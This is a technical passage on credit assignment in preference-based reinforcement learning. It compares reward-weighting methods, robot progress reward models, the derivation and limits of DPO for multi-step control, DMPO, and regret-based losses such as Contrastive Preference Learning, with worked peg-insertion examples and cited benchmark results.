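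These gains don't transfer directly to preferences, because a numerical return carries far more information than the answer to one comparison, and this learner could also keep making new attempts. A good prediction also doesn't identify a cause. Suppose one operator makes most of the successful attempts and reaches for the peg along an unusual path. A network that predicts success from past steps will raise its forecast during the reach, and the later grip will then add little. The credit therefore goes to the earliest sign of success, whether or not it contributed to the success.

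### Weighting the steps of a segment

Preference-based methods face the same problem with less information. In *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that a network trained with the standard loss gave nearly the same reward to every step of a segment in a Meta-World task where the arm closes a box. In another task, where the arm unplugs a peg, more than 40% of the true rewards were below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, while most of the learned rewards were around 0.4 to 0.5. These results resemble the even split produced by pushing every step's reward equally.

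The loss gives every step's reward a gradient of the same size throughout training. This is a more basic cause of the flat reward curve than the paper's explanation, that the loss stops separating two segments once the preferred one has the higher total. That explanation is too strong, since the gradient shrinks gradually and is still 0.12 when the preferred segment leads by 2 points. A flat curve also isn't harmful in itself, because a shaped reward may look nothing like the true one, so success rates are better evidence than the resemblance between two reward curves.

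Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, replaced the plain sum with a weighted one:

S(σ) = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

The reward rₜ depends on the steps up to t, so the same action can earn different rewards after different histories. The weight wₜ, which sets how much step t counts, depends on the whole segment, and the weights sum to 1. A transformer produces both, using its attention mechanism to compute the weights. The motivation comes from psychology, since people tend to judge an experience by a few striking moments.

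The tests used labels from real people and fixed datasets from three families of tasks: locomotion, manipulation with a robot arm, and AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze. Every policy was trained with Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), an offline reinforcement learning algorithm. Each score below is an average over four datasets, with eight runs per dataset.

| Tasks | True reward | Standard reward network | Network with memory | Preference Transformer |
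|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Locomotion | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Manipulation | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The gain on AntMaze is large. On locomotion, most of the gain comes from a single Hopper dataset, where the score rose from 11.6 to 84.5. The average gain on the other three locomotion datasets is about 4 points. Locomotion results are also weak evidence about credit assignment, because policies can earn high returns on D4RL even with incorrect rewards. Gao and colleagues chose Meta-World for that reason. On eight Meta-World tasks with 100 labels, they found average success rates of 43% for Preference Transformer and 45% for the standard network. With 200 labels, the rates were 50% for Preference Transformer and 42% for the standard network.

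It is also unclear how much the weights contribute. The model trains on the weighted sum, but the second stage receives only the rewards rₜ. A step with a weight near 0 hardly affects the fit, so its reward can be almost anything, and the policy then trains on that reward unweighted. The weights are learned from the same verdicts as the rewards, so they add no information about what the judge noticed.

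*Hindsight PRIOR*, which Mudit Verma and Katherine Metcalf introduced in 2024, takes its weights from elsewhere. It trains a model to predict how the state will change and treats the steps that matter most for these predictions as important. An additional loss then pulls the reward of each step towards a share of the segment's predicted total:

target for step t = wₜ × (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ)

An advantage of this cue is that it doesn't depend on a small number of labels. But a step that matters for predicting motion may not matter to the judge. Closing the gripper changes what happens next wherever on the peg it grips, while a collision that damages the peg may hardly change the motion. And since these weights are never negative, every step in a segment with a positive total gets a positive target. The wobble in the successful peg attempt would get a smaller reward than the grip, but not a penalty.

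Gao and colleagues tested this form of redistribution with their own weights, so their results are evidence about the additional loss, not the original cue. With 200 labels, this method averaged 36% success on three Meta-World tasks, compared with 32% for the standard network and 61% for a weighted sum using the same weights. Gao and colleagues suspect that the additional loss conflicts with the preference loss.

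### Similarity to an expert

The weights in those tests come from a recording of an expert. Search-Based Preference Weighting, the method that Gao and colleagues propose, measures the distance dₜ from each state and action in a judged segment to the most similar state and action in the recording. It then sets

wₜ = exp(−dₜ/c) / [exp(−d₁/c) + exp(−d₂/c) + … + exp(−dₖ/c)]

Steps that resemble the expert's get more weight. The constant c controls how sharply the weights differ, and a very large c gives every step the same weight.

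With one demonstration and 200 preference labels, the method averaged 69% success on eight Meta-World tasks, compared with 42% for the standard network. With 100 labels, the averages were 62% and 45%. On individual tasks, the standard deviation across five runs was often above 10 points. With 200 labels, success improved most on sweeping an object, from 23% to 75%, and rose from 2% to 41% on closing a box. When the 200 labels came from real people, the method closed the box in 56% of attempts, compared with 19% for Preference Transformer.

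The standard network had no demonstration, so these comparisons combine the effect of the weights with the effect of extra data. Gao and colleagues therefore tried other ways of using the demonstration. Training the policy to imitate it before learning from preferences helped little or not at all. With 100 labels, a method that adds artificial comparisons between expert and ordinary behaviour beat the weighted sum at sweeping an object (68% success against 50%), but the weighted sum did better on most tasks.

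The weights can still put the most credit or blame on the wrong steps. Each weight multiplies the push on its step, giving it a size of wₜ(1 − P). In the successful peg attempt, the central grip resembles the expert's and the wobble doesn't, so the grip correctly gets the larger increase. In the failed attempt, the off-centre grip gets a small weight because it is unlike the expert's, and the smooth carry gets a large one because it is similar. Training then lowers the score of the smooth carry more than that of the bad grip. Similarity to an expert is therefore better for identifying good steps in good segments than for identifying the mistake in a bad one. It also depends on the distance measure, and a grip that is off by a centimetre may differ very little from the expert's by that measure.

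### Trusting the learned reward less

Tu and colleagues do not change where the reward is placed, but make the second stage more conservative. Their policy is a Decision Transformer, which learns to imitate recorded actions given a target return. Given a high target return at state 1 in the six-state example, it would follow the recorded attempt through state 3. A second term in the training objective favours actions with high Q-values. Its weight starts at zero and grows during training, so the policy begins by imitating whole attempts and only later combines parts of them.

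On nine D4RL locomotion datasets with labels from crowd workers, this method averaged 82.9, compared with 73.3 for IQL with a learned reward and 77.4 for the best earlier method. On tasks with a simulated robot hand, this method scored 49.1 and IQL scored 38.1. Imitation alone did worse than IQL on locomotion, at 67.5, so the policy needs to combine parts of different attempts. Caution makes the policy less likely to adopt combinations that only look good, but it also delays useful ones, such as a central grip with a smooth carry when no recording contains both.

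### Reward models for many robots

The methods described so far train a new reward network for each task. Since 2025, researchers have also trained large general-purpose models that take a video of a robot and its instruction, and score each frame. Most of these models learn from *progress* labels, which estimate how much of the task is complete. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) combines such labels with comparisons of whole attempts. Its training data contain more than a million attempts by 21 kinds of robot, including many failures.

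Robometer uses comparisons differently from Christiano and colleagues. In a successful demonstration with T frames, the target score for frame t is t/T, and the scores don't have to add up to a particular total. A separate output, which shares most of the network, predicts which of two videos better fulfils the instruction. The training program creates these comparisons without human judges by pairing successes with failures, videos of the right task with videos of the wrong one, and normal videos with versions that run partly backwards. The rewound frames get falling progress targets, so the model also learns what undoing progress looks like.

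The team tested how much comparisons helped on unfamiliar robots and scenes by measuring how well the final scores ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no relation. Progress labels alone gave 0.31, adding comparisons gave 0.54, and adding failed attempts gave 0.64. RoboReward, an earlier model that scores progress from 1 to 5, reached at most 0.50. In all three versions, the scores for successful videos had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.95 with elapsed time, so a model can track successful attempts closely and still be poor at recognising failure.

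Better ranking led to better policies. On a real robot arm, reinforcement learning with Robometer's scores raised the success rate of a pretrained policy from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes, while RoboReward's scores raised it to 55%. On a two-stage task, Robometer's scores raised the success rate from 20% to 70%, and RoboReward's did not improve it. Each figure comes from 20 trials. RoboReward often gave full marks for handling the wrong object. In a similar case from *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a robot told to put an onion in a pot moved an egg instead, and two versions of RoboReward scored the attempt 4 and 5 out of 5.

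The target t/T itself splits credit evenly, so every frame of a successful demonstration adds the same amount of progress, even when the arm wobbles or waits. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) criticise this assumption in their survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, because real progress comes in jumps and plateaus. They also note that a reward can improve a policy without measuring progress accurately. One reason is shaping. If an algorithm adds the discounted change in predicted progress to a reward for success, predicted progress plays the part of Φ, and errors in it don't change the best policy. An algorithm that uses the progress score itself as the reward at every step lacks this guarantee, and may reward a robot for lingering just short of the goal.

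Dense scores also leave less credit assignment for the reinforcement learning stage. When Liang and colleagues trained policies from fixed recordings, Robometer's rewards worked best with a discount of 0.9, the lowest they tried, at which a reward 50 steps away counts for only 0.5% of its full value. That is enough when the score changes soon after a good or bad action, but not when the error is an off-centre grip that looks fine on camera. Robometer has no access to contact forces or grasp stability, so its score may not fall until the peg jams, and the value estimates then have to propagate the penalty back over a hundred steps.

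## Why the DPO loss fits one reply and not a stretch of control

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the reinforcement learning stage by using the policy's own probabilities as the scores in the Bradley-Terry loss. It therefore has no value estimates to account for what happens after an action. This isn't a problem for a chatbot's reply, because the terms a value estimate would supply cancel, but those terms usually don't cancel for segments of robot data.

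### The derivation for one reply

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from an objective that developers already used to train language models with reinforcement learning. For a prompt x, the policy π should give replies y that earn a high reward r(x, y), without moving far from a reference policy π_ref, which is usually the model before preference training:

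maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E is the average over replies from π. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over the same replies, and it is zero only when the two policies match. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference.

The best policy has an exact formula:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

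The exponential raises the probability of high-reward replies. The normalising term Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible replies, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is highest when π equals π*, which proves the formula.

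Computing Z(x) for a language model is impractical because the sum covers every possible reply. The Bradley-Terry model, however, needs only the difference between two rewards. Both replies answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels. The difference is then

D = β log[π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)]

and the DPO loss is log(1 + e^(−D)), the usual preference loss. Each of the two terms in D is the *implicit reward* of a reply.

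Suppose a prompt has only two possible replies, equally likely under the reference policy, with rewards of 2 and 0, and β is 1. Then Z(x) is 4.19, and the best policy gives the replies probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Their implicit rewards are 0.57 and −1.43. Both are 1.43 below the true rewards, but the gap between them is still 2. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any function of the prompt alone to the reward changes neither the preferences nor the best policy.

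### What the cancellation needs

The two replies must share a prompt so that the normalising term cancels. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) points out that with single rated replies instead of pairs, the term remains and a model has to learn it. The judge must also choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, using the same reward that the policy should maximise. That reward must cover everything that matters, and nothing important can happen after the reply.

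*New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) lists two further premises. The policy must be flexible enough to match π*, and the reference policy must give every reply a probability above zero. Language models come close to meeting both. A robot policy that outputs a single bell curve over actions may fail the first, for instance when an object has two good grips with a bad one between them. This problem comes from continuous actions and would arise even in one-step tasks.

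### From one action to many

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, repeated the derivation with each token as a separate action. The policy now pays the KL penalty at every step, and an action must account for later rewards as well as its own. Without discounting, the best achievable values satisfy the *soft Bellman equation*:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

V(s) = β log Σₐ π_ref(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β)

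Here V(s) is the highest expected return from state s after subtracting the KL penalties. The equation is "soft" because it computes V(s) as a smooth average over actions, weighted toward the best one, whereas the ordinary equation takes the maximum. For continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum.

The best policy has the same form as before, with Q in place of the reward and V in place of β log Z:

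π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp([Q(s, a) − V(s)]/β)

Taking logarithms and substituting for Q gives the implicit reward of one step:

β log[π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)] − V(s)

This is an advantage, not a reward. Adding it up over a segment that runs from state s₁ to state sₖ₊₁, and rearranging, gives

return = summed implicit reward + V(s₁) − V(sₖ₊₁) + luck

The values of the states in between cancel, as the added terms do in potential-based reward shaping. The luck term is the sum, over all steps, of the value of the state reached minus the value expected beforehand. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) derives a start value and a luck term in the same way for language models that use tools.

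If a judge compares segments by return, the correct D contains the differences in all four terms. The DPO loss contains only the difference in summed implicit reward. Text generation makes the omission harmless:

- Both replies start from the same prompt, so their start values cancel.
- Both run to an end-of-reply marker, after which there are no more rewards, so their end values are zero.
- The chosen token fixes the next state exactly, so there is no luck.

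Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, implicit rewards can reproduce the preferences and the best policy of any per-token reward. Segments of robot data usually meet none of these conditions exactly.

### Two segments with different starts

The table shows two segments with no luck and no discounting, with β set to 1.

| | Segment A | Segment B |
|---|---|---|
| Return | 3 | 1 |
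| Value at the start | 10 | 4 |
| Value at the end | 5 | 3 |
| Implicit reward under the best policy | 3 + 5 − 10 = −2 | 1 + 3 − 4 = 0 |

In segment A, the arm might start with the peg well gripped beside the hole, earn some reward for moving closer, and then knock the peg loose. In segment B, it might start far from the peg and approach it sensibly. Segment A's starting state is worth 10 points, but the arm earns 3 and ends in a state worth 5, which leaves it 2 points short. Segment B's starting state is worth 4 points, and the arm earns 1 and ends in a state worth 3, so there is no shortfall.

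A judge who goes by return prefers A with probability 0.88. Under the best policy, D is −2, so the DPO loss assigns that preference a probability of only 0.12. Averaged over the judge's answers, the loss is 1.89 for the best policy and 0.69 for the untrained reference policy, which gives both segments an implicit reward of 0. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.37 when D is +2. Training therefore makes A's actions more likely relative to B's, even though A's are worse, and more labels of the same kind would reinforce the mistake.

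A separate reward model can handle these labels because it can assign high rewards in some states and low rewards in others. It can learn totals of 3 and 1, and reinforcement learning can then reveal that the actions in A made poor use of a good position. With DPO, the policy's probabilities must add up to 1 in every state, so the scores can compare actions within a state but cannot record that one state is better than another. If a segment wins because it started in a better state, DPO can only attribute the win to the segment's actions.

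The error depends on how people judge segments. If they compared how far each segment fell short of the best behaviour, as the regret model assumes, the leftover terms would not arise.

### Which premises robot data can meet

Many simulators are nearly deterministic and can be reset to a chosen starting state, so DPO's premises can be met in control. How many of those premises hold depends on how the experimenter collects the data.

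| Data | Same start | Terminal end | Deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two replies to one prompt | yes | yes | yes |
| Complete simulated attempts from one reset | yes | yes, if the state includes the time left | yes |
| Simulated segments from one reset | yes | usually not | yes |
| Segments cut from simulated recordings | no | usually not | yes |
| Complete attempts by a real robot | approximately | yes | no |
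| Segments cut from real recordings | no | usually not | no |

A difference between the starting states of two segments matters if it changes their value, meaning how well the arm can do from each. Starts several centimetres apart do no harm if their values are equal, while a slight difference in grip can matter a great deal. Resetting a simulator before each attempt solves the problem for new data but not for existing recordings. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) note in *SP3O* that some environments cannot supply segments with the same start at all.

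**Terminal end.** Suppose two segments start from the same state and end halfway through the carry, one with a central grip and the other with an off-centre one. If only an insertion earns a reward, both returns are 0, and a judge who goes by return picks either segment with equal probability. With the chances of success from the shaping example, and ignoring the KL penalty, the implicit rewards should be +0.3 for the central grip and −0.3 for the off-centre one, but the judge's answers contain no information about the grip. Running every attempt to the end would fix this, but people would have to judge much longer videos. GRAPE, a method for large robot policies, applies a loss of this type to whole attempts.

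An attempt that stops at a time limit meets the condition only if the state includes the time left. Otherwise the same state could be worth a lot early in the attempt and nothing on the last step. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that each reward corresponds to exactly one optimal Q-function when the process cannot return to an earlier state. Text generation meets this requirement because text only gets longer. A robot arm can return to an earlier position, but adding a step counter to the state keeps the state from repeating. They caution that their reading of a language model as a Q-function does not generally hold in continuous spaces. However, they extend the proof to image generators, whose actions are continuous, by including a step counter in the state, so continuous actions alone don't invalidate the derivation.

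When transitions are random, DPO can favor the action with the lower average return. Luck averages to zero over many attempts, but it can still bias preferences. Suppose a fast insertion earns 20 points with a probability of 0.3 and nothing otherwise, while a slow one always earns 3. The fast one is worth 6 on average, but a judge who compares the two by return will choose it only 30% of the time, because it usually fails. DPO then promotes the slow insertion, even with unlimited data from complete attempts with the same start. A two-stage method can give the successful and failed outcomes different rewards, and its value estimates will weight them by how often they occur.

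Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, describe the same confusion in recorded data from several policies, where a poor policy can reach a good state by chance. Xiong and colleagues show that the luck term is at most four times the square root of the summed variances of the next-state values, with a probability of at least 0.9. If each of 64 steps adds luck with a standard deviation of 0.1, the total has a standard deviation of 0.8 and the bound is 3.2. Over 500 steps, the standard deviation rises to 2.2 and the bound to 8.9.

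Physics simulators avoid this problem if the state contains everything the simulator uses to compute the next step. If the policy's inputs leave out a velocity or the friction of the peg, the outcome looks random from the policy's side. Text-based agents can avoid the problem more easily. Xiong and colleagues trained language models to solve maths problems with a code interpreter, which returns the same result each time it runs the same code. Their multi-step DPO loss leaves out the interpreter's output and scores only what the model wrote. With new attempts collected during training, one 7-billion-parameter model improved from 77.5% to 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and from 46.1% to 51.2% on the harder MATH set. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) also assumes repeatable results, in its case for software tasks.

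For random environments, Xiong and colleagues suggest training a value network to estimate the luck term and adding the estimate to the comparison as a margin. They did not test this, and they acknowledge that it makes direct preference learning less distinct from ordinary reinforcement learning. It would also remove most of the simplicity that made DPO attractive.

Discounting can also shift D, even when all three premises hold. If the values use a discount γ but the judge adds up rewards without one, the values of the intermediate states no longer cancel, and each leaves a remainder of (1 − γ)V(s). At γ = 0.99, if the states in one 64-step segment are each worth 5 points more than those in the other, these remainders shift D by about 3.

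### A correct optimum with uncertain credit

When the premises hold, the best policy minimises the expected loss, but training on a finite dataset may still credit the wrong actions. Like other losses on summed scores, the DPO loss doesn't identify which tokens in a reply made it preferred. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that the training data determine how closely the learned advantages match the true ones.

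Language models allow a test of DPO's credit assignment without the leftover terms, and the early evidence was encouraging. In their 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, then inserted two errors into a correct summary, changing a salary offer of $38,000 to $250,000 and an entry-level job to a management position. The implicit rewards changed at both errors and little elsewhere. A search that kept the five partial summaries the model rated most probable also won 10 to 15% more comparisons than ordinary generation, which suggests that the scores of unfinished text are informative. Keeping more than five produced very long summaries and worse results. The paper gives few examples of credit assignment, though, and calls for larger studies.

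Later examples are less favourable. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a maths solution in which DPO gives high rewards to line breaks but misses the amounts of money that decide whether the answer is right. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a pair of replies in which DPO identified several wrong tokens but otherwise gave nearly uniform rewards, much like the even split in the peg example.

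Chen and colleagues also found that a model that scored only complete answers could pick the preferred answer more accurately than their token-level model, yet lead to worse policies. A model's accuracy at comparing whole answers is therefore a poor guide to whether it assigns credit correctly within them.

*ProcessBench* (2024) tests this more systematically by asking models to find the first wrong step in a maths solution. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on solutions with an error and one on correct solutions. A model that found 15% of the errors and passed 50% of the correct solutions would score 23. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), a reward model trained with DPO averaged an F1 score of 23.2 when it scored everything up to the end of a step, and 27.8 when it scored only the step itself. The second method is closer to the theory, in which the implicit reward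 summed over a single step is that step's advantage.

A different DPO-trained model averaged 43.2 in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026). It scored 72.1 on grade-school problems but only 26.7 on the competition problems of Omni-MATH. The scoring threshold was chosen on the grade-school problems, which favours the score on those problems. A model trained with DPO on whole-answer preferences can evidently locate some errors, but it becomes unreliable when the reasoning is harder.

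Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) argue in *Se-DPO* that much of the noise in token rewards comes from measuring them too early in training. The set of tokens with the largest implicit rewards changed considerably during a run, and the ranking settled only gradually. The comparison is with the model's own final ranking, so it shows that the credit becomes stable but not whether it is correct.

Their method gives more weight to tokens with large implicit rewards where the reference model was confident. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it had a win rate of 50.6% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, compared with 40.8% for DPO, but it scored 6.9 out of 10 on MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, compared with 8.2 for DPO. The weights come from the model itself, so they add no information about what the judge preferred.

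*2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) did add such information. Because a preferred reply can contain poor sentences, the paper had GPT-4 rate every sentence on five criteria and used the ratings to weight the DPO loss. The win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 29.4% to 30.3% for one model and from 25.9% to 27.0% for another, with a margin of error of about 2 points. Either GPT-4's ratings were a weak guide, or imprecise credit does little harm in ordinary chat. Even if the second explanation is right, imprecise credit could do more harm in robotics, where robots usually have far fewer comparisons to learn from and can fail a whole task because of one bad grip.

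### A repair for several turns

In *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) change the DPO objective so that the normalising term cancels again. Their method, DMPO, is for language models that act over several turns, for example by searching an online shop. They argue that DPO's normalising term depends on the state and so cannot cancel over several turns. That is too broad, because the terms do cancel in deterministic environments when both trajectories have the same start and run to the end.

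DMPO penalises changes in the *occupancy* d(s, a), the discounted share of time that a policy spends in state s taking action a. If each share could change freely, the best one would be

d*(s, a) = d_ref(s, a) · exp(r(s, a)/β) / Z

This formula uses the same Z for all states. Every step of a trajectory contributes one log Z, so the total would still differ between trajectories of different lengths. DMPO therefore divides each discounted return by the sum of its discount weights. This leaves one β log Z per trajectory, and these terms cancel when one return is subtracted from the other.

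The next step is to replace occupancies with policy probabilities. The probability of reaching a state is a product of all the earlier action and transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio d/d_ref. In the final loss, each action's log-probability ratio has the weight

φ(t, T) = γᵗ(1 − γ^(T−t)) / (1 − γ^T)

where t counts from 0 and T is the length of the trajectory. In a five-step attempt with γ = 0.9, the weights are 1, 0.76, 0.54, 0.34 and 0.16. Early actions count more because they affect every later state. But the reach for the peg would always get more credit than the grip, even if the grip decided the outcome.

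The method's replacement step assumes that each state has only one possible history, which limits where the method applies. The assumption holds for a language agent whose state contains the whole conversation. But a robot arm can reach the same position in many ways, so its occupancy is a sum over all of them, and the transition probabilities no longer cancel.

The formula for d* also lets the occupancy of each state-action pair change independently of the others, which no policy can achieve. An arm cannot spend more time lifting a well-gripped peg without first gripping the peg well more often, and it cannot choose its starting state. Enforcing these limits brings a value term for each state back into the formula. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal occupancies may be unattainable and describe DMPO as a good approximation.

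The experiments used 7-billion-parameter language models in text environments, with expert trajectories as the preferred examples. The table compares Llama-2's average rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the rejected trajectories included repeated actions and meaningless text.

| Environment | DPO | DMPO |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.641 | 0.666 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | 0.601 | 0.619 |
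| ScienceWorld, new tasks | 0.576 | 0.584 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks), familiar | 0.474 | 0.433 |
| ALFWorld, new tasks | 0.540 | 0.550 |

With cleaner rejected trajectories, DMPO scored 0.724 on familiar ScienceWorld tasks, compared with 0.685 for a DPO-based method, while the two scored almost the same on WebShop. DPO's results also fell quickly as the rejected trajectories got longer, while DMPO's were more stable. Length normalisation and smaller weights on noisy late actions could explain these gains even if the occupancy argument were wrong. Developers still use DMPO for text-based agents. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026), for example, uses it to train models to work in a computer terminal. None of these tests involves continuous actions or a physical robot.

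## Regret-based losses that train the policy directly

On segments of robot data, the DPO loss compares sums of advantages, but its derivation assumes that judges compare returns. Changing that assumption removes the mismatch without changing the loss. If judges prefer the segment with better decisions, even when the other collected more reward, their answers directly reflect summed advantages. Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) assumes that judges choose this way and trains a policy on segments with any starting states, without a reward model or value estimates.

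### Return or regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that judges compare the regret of two segments instead of their returns. The regret of one step is

regret(s, a) = V*(s) − Q*(s, a)

The stars mean that the arm acts optimally from then on. An action's regret is the expected return it gives up compared with an optimal action, so it is 0 for an optimal action and positive for a mistake. A segment's regret is the sum over its steps, and the probability of preferring σ⁺ to σ⁻ is the logistic function of regret(σ⁻) − regret(σ⁺). Regret is the negative of the optimal advantage, so a judge who compares segments by regret is comparing their sums of advantages.

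Suppose a gripper is ten moves away from a peg, and each move costs 1 point until it arrives. Two segments start there and last two moves each. In one the gripper moves towards the peg, in the other it moves away, and neither segment reaches the peg. Both have a return of −2, so a judge who goes by return has no preference. Without luck, the regret of a whole segment simplifies to

regret = V*(start) − [return + V*(end)]

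The segment that moves towards the peg has a regret of −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0, and the one that moves away has a regret of −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4. A judge who compares segments by regret picks the first one 98% of the time.

Hejna and colleagues make the same point with a task that gives 1 point at the goal and nothing elsewhere. Their example needs a discount or a time limit, because without either, an optimal arm would eventually reach the goal from anywhere, and moving away would not reduce its total reward.

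The two accounts can also favour opposite segments. In an example from Knox and colleagues, one car is speeding towards a brick wall when the clip ends, and another escapes a crash but scrapes the wall. The first car has the higher return because it hasn't hit anything yet, but the second has the lower regret.

Q* averages over what might happen next, so regret ignores luck when chance affects the outcome. In the earlier example, the fast insertion earns 20 points 30% of the time and the slow one always earns 3. A judge who goes by regret favours the fast insertion even when it fails, because it earns 6 points on average. Regret and return give the same preferences when both segments start in the same state, both run to the end of the task and chance doesn't affect the outcome. The DPO loss is correct for a judge who goes by return under the same conditions.

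### What unlimited answers would reveal

Knox and colleagues asked how much a learner could infer if a judge compared every possible pair of segments of a fixed length infinitely often. They call a preference model *identifiable* if every reward that fits all these comparisons has the same optimal policies as the judge's reward.

The regret model is identifiable. Regret can't fall below 0, and it reaches 0 only for segments in which every action is optimal, so these segments rank above all others. Any reward that reproduces the judges' ranking must put the same segments at the top and so make the same actions optimal in every state. The proof holds whether judges are noisy or perfectly consistent, as long as they favour the segment with lower regret more than half the time.

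The return model can fail this test if judges never make mistakes. Suppose a safe action earns 0 points, and a risky one is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10 points. The risky action is better on average if the prize is 11 points and worse if it is 9. In both cases, judges who compare returns rank the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss, so their answers can't show which action is better.

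The return model also fails when attempts can end early, because comparisons don't reveal a constant added to the reward. In such grid tasks, Knox and colleagues found that learning with the return model performed catastrophically unless they corrected for the constant. If segments are only one step long, the discount doesn't affect the answers either, although it may determine which policy is best.

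Unlike the proof by Skalse and colleagues for returns, the proof for regret doesn't require logistic errors or fragments of different lengths. But it requires answers about every possible segment, which no robot dataset contains.

### What people compare

To find out how people judge segments, Knox and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed them a delivery van driving around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50. Each move deducted 1 or 2 points depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants learned these amounts as sums of money and drove the van themselves before they each judged 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task or weren't paying attention, the team had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

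Given the true rewards, the regret model predicted these answers with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the return model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving a typical answer a probability of 0.57, 0.54 and 0.50, respectively. Regret therefore describes people's preferences better than return does, but it still predicts individual answers only weakly. Part of the remaining loss is unavoidable because participants could also say that two segments were equally good.

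In another test, pairs of segments were grouped by their difference in return. Within these groups, people still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. Start and end states therefore influenced their answers independently of the rewards collected in between.

The team also learned rewards from the answers and planned routes with them. With batches of about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the return model. With batches of about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. The team had added a second set of pairs purely to improve the return model's results, and without that set, the return model's policy did worse than random driving.

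This is encouraging for regret-based methods, but a van on a grid is much easier to judge than a robot arm, because the van has only four possible moves and the judge can see the whole map. Knox and colleagues did choose a map on which bad driving is easy to spot but the best route is hard to work out, so their participants could not follow the regret model perfectly.

The way researchers ask for judgments also matters. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people judge segments by either return or regret, again with the delivery van. Showing people each segment's return or regret shifted their answers towards that measure, but this requires the true reward, so it isn't an option in practice. Teaching people to calculate one of the measures also worked, with ten people in each group. Training people on regret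 led to better learned rewards than no training. Training them on return made the learned rewards worse, which the team attributes to the return model's problems with identifiability.

Regret training did not measurably shift people's answers on a new task. People learned the calculation with the van and then judged a spaceship game with different rewards. The group trained on return still shifted towards return, but the group trained on regret answered much like the untrained group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired people out. The untrained group was also already close to the regret model, which left less room for training to help. The rewards learned from the regret-trained group's answers did improve.

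Changing only the question had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly towards return, while asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the team asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people take luck into account, but their answers moved towards regret instead. These groups had only nine or ten people each.

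Existing datasets may therefore contain different kinds of judgment. For example, Christiano and colleagues told raters to judge only the events in the clip, which discourages the looking ahead that a regret-based loss requires.

### From regret to a loss on the policy

CPL, which Hejna and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns the regret model into a training loss. Because regret is the negative of the optimal advantage A*, the regret model is a Bradley-Terry model in which each segment's score is

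S(σ) = A*(s₁, a₁) + A*(s₂, a₂) + … + A*(sₖ, aₖ)

A network could learn these advantages directly, but not every function is a valid optimal advantage. CPL uses maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for staying somewhat random by subtracting α log π(a | s) from the reward at every step. The constant α sets the size of this bonus. The best policy for this objective is

π*(a | s) = exp(A*(s, a)/α)

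Since probabilities must add up to 1, the exponentials of the advantages in each state must do so as well. Enforcing this rule on a large network with continuous actions is impractical. A policy satisfies it automatically, so CPL trains the policy and reads the advantages off it. Taking logarithms gives

A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s)

and replacing π* with the policy in training gives a segment the score

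S(σ) = α log π(a₁ | s₁) + α log π(a₂ | s₂) + … + α log π(aₖ | sₖ)

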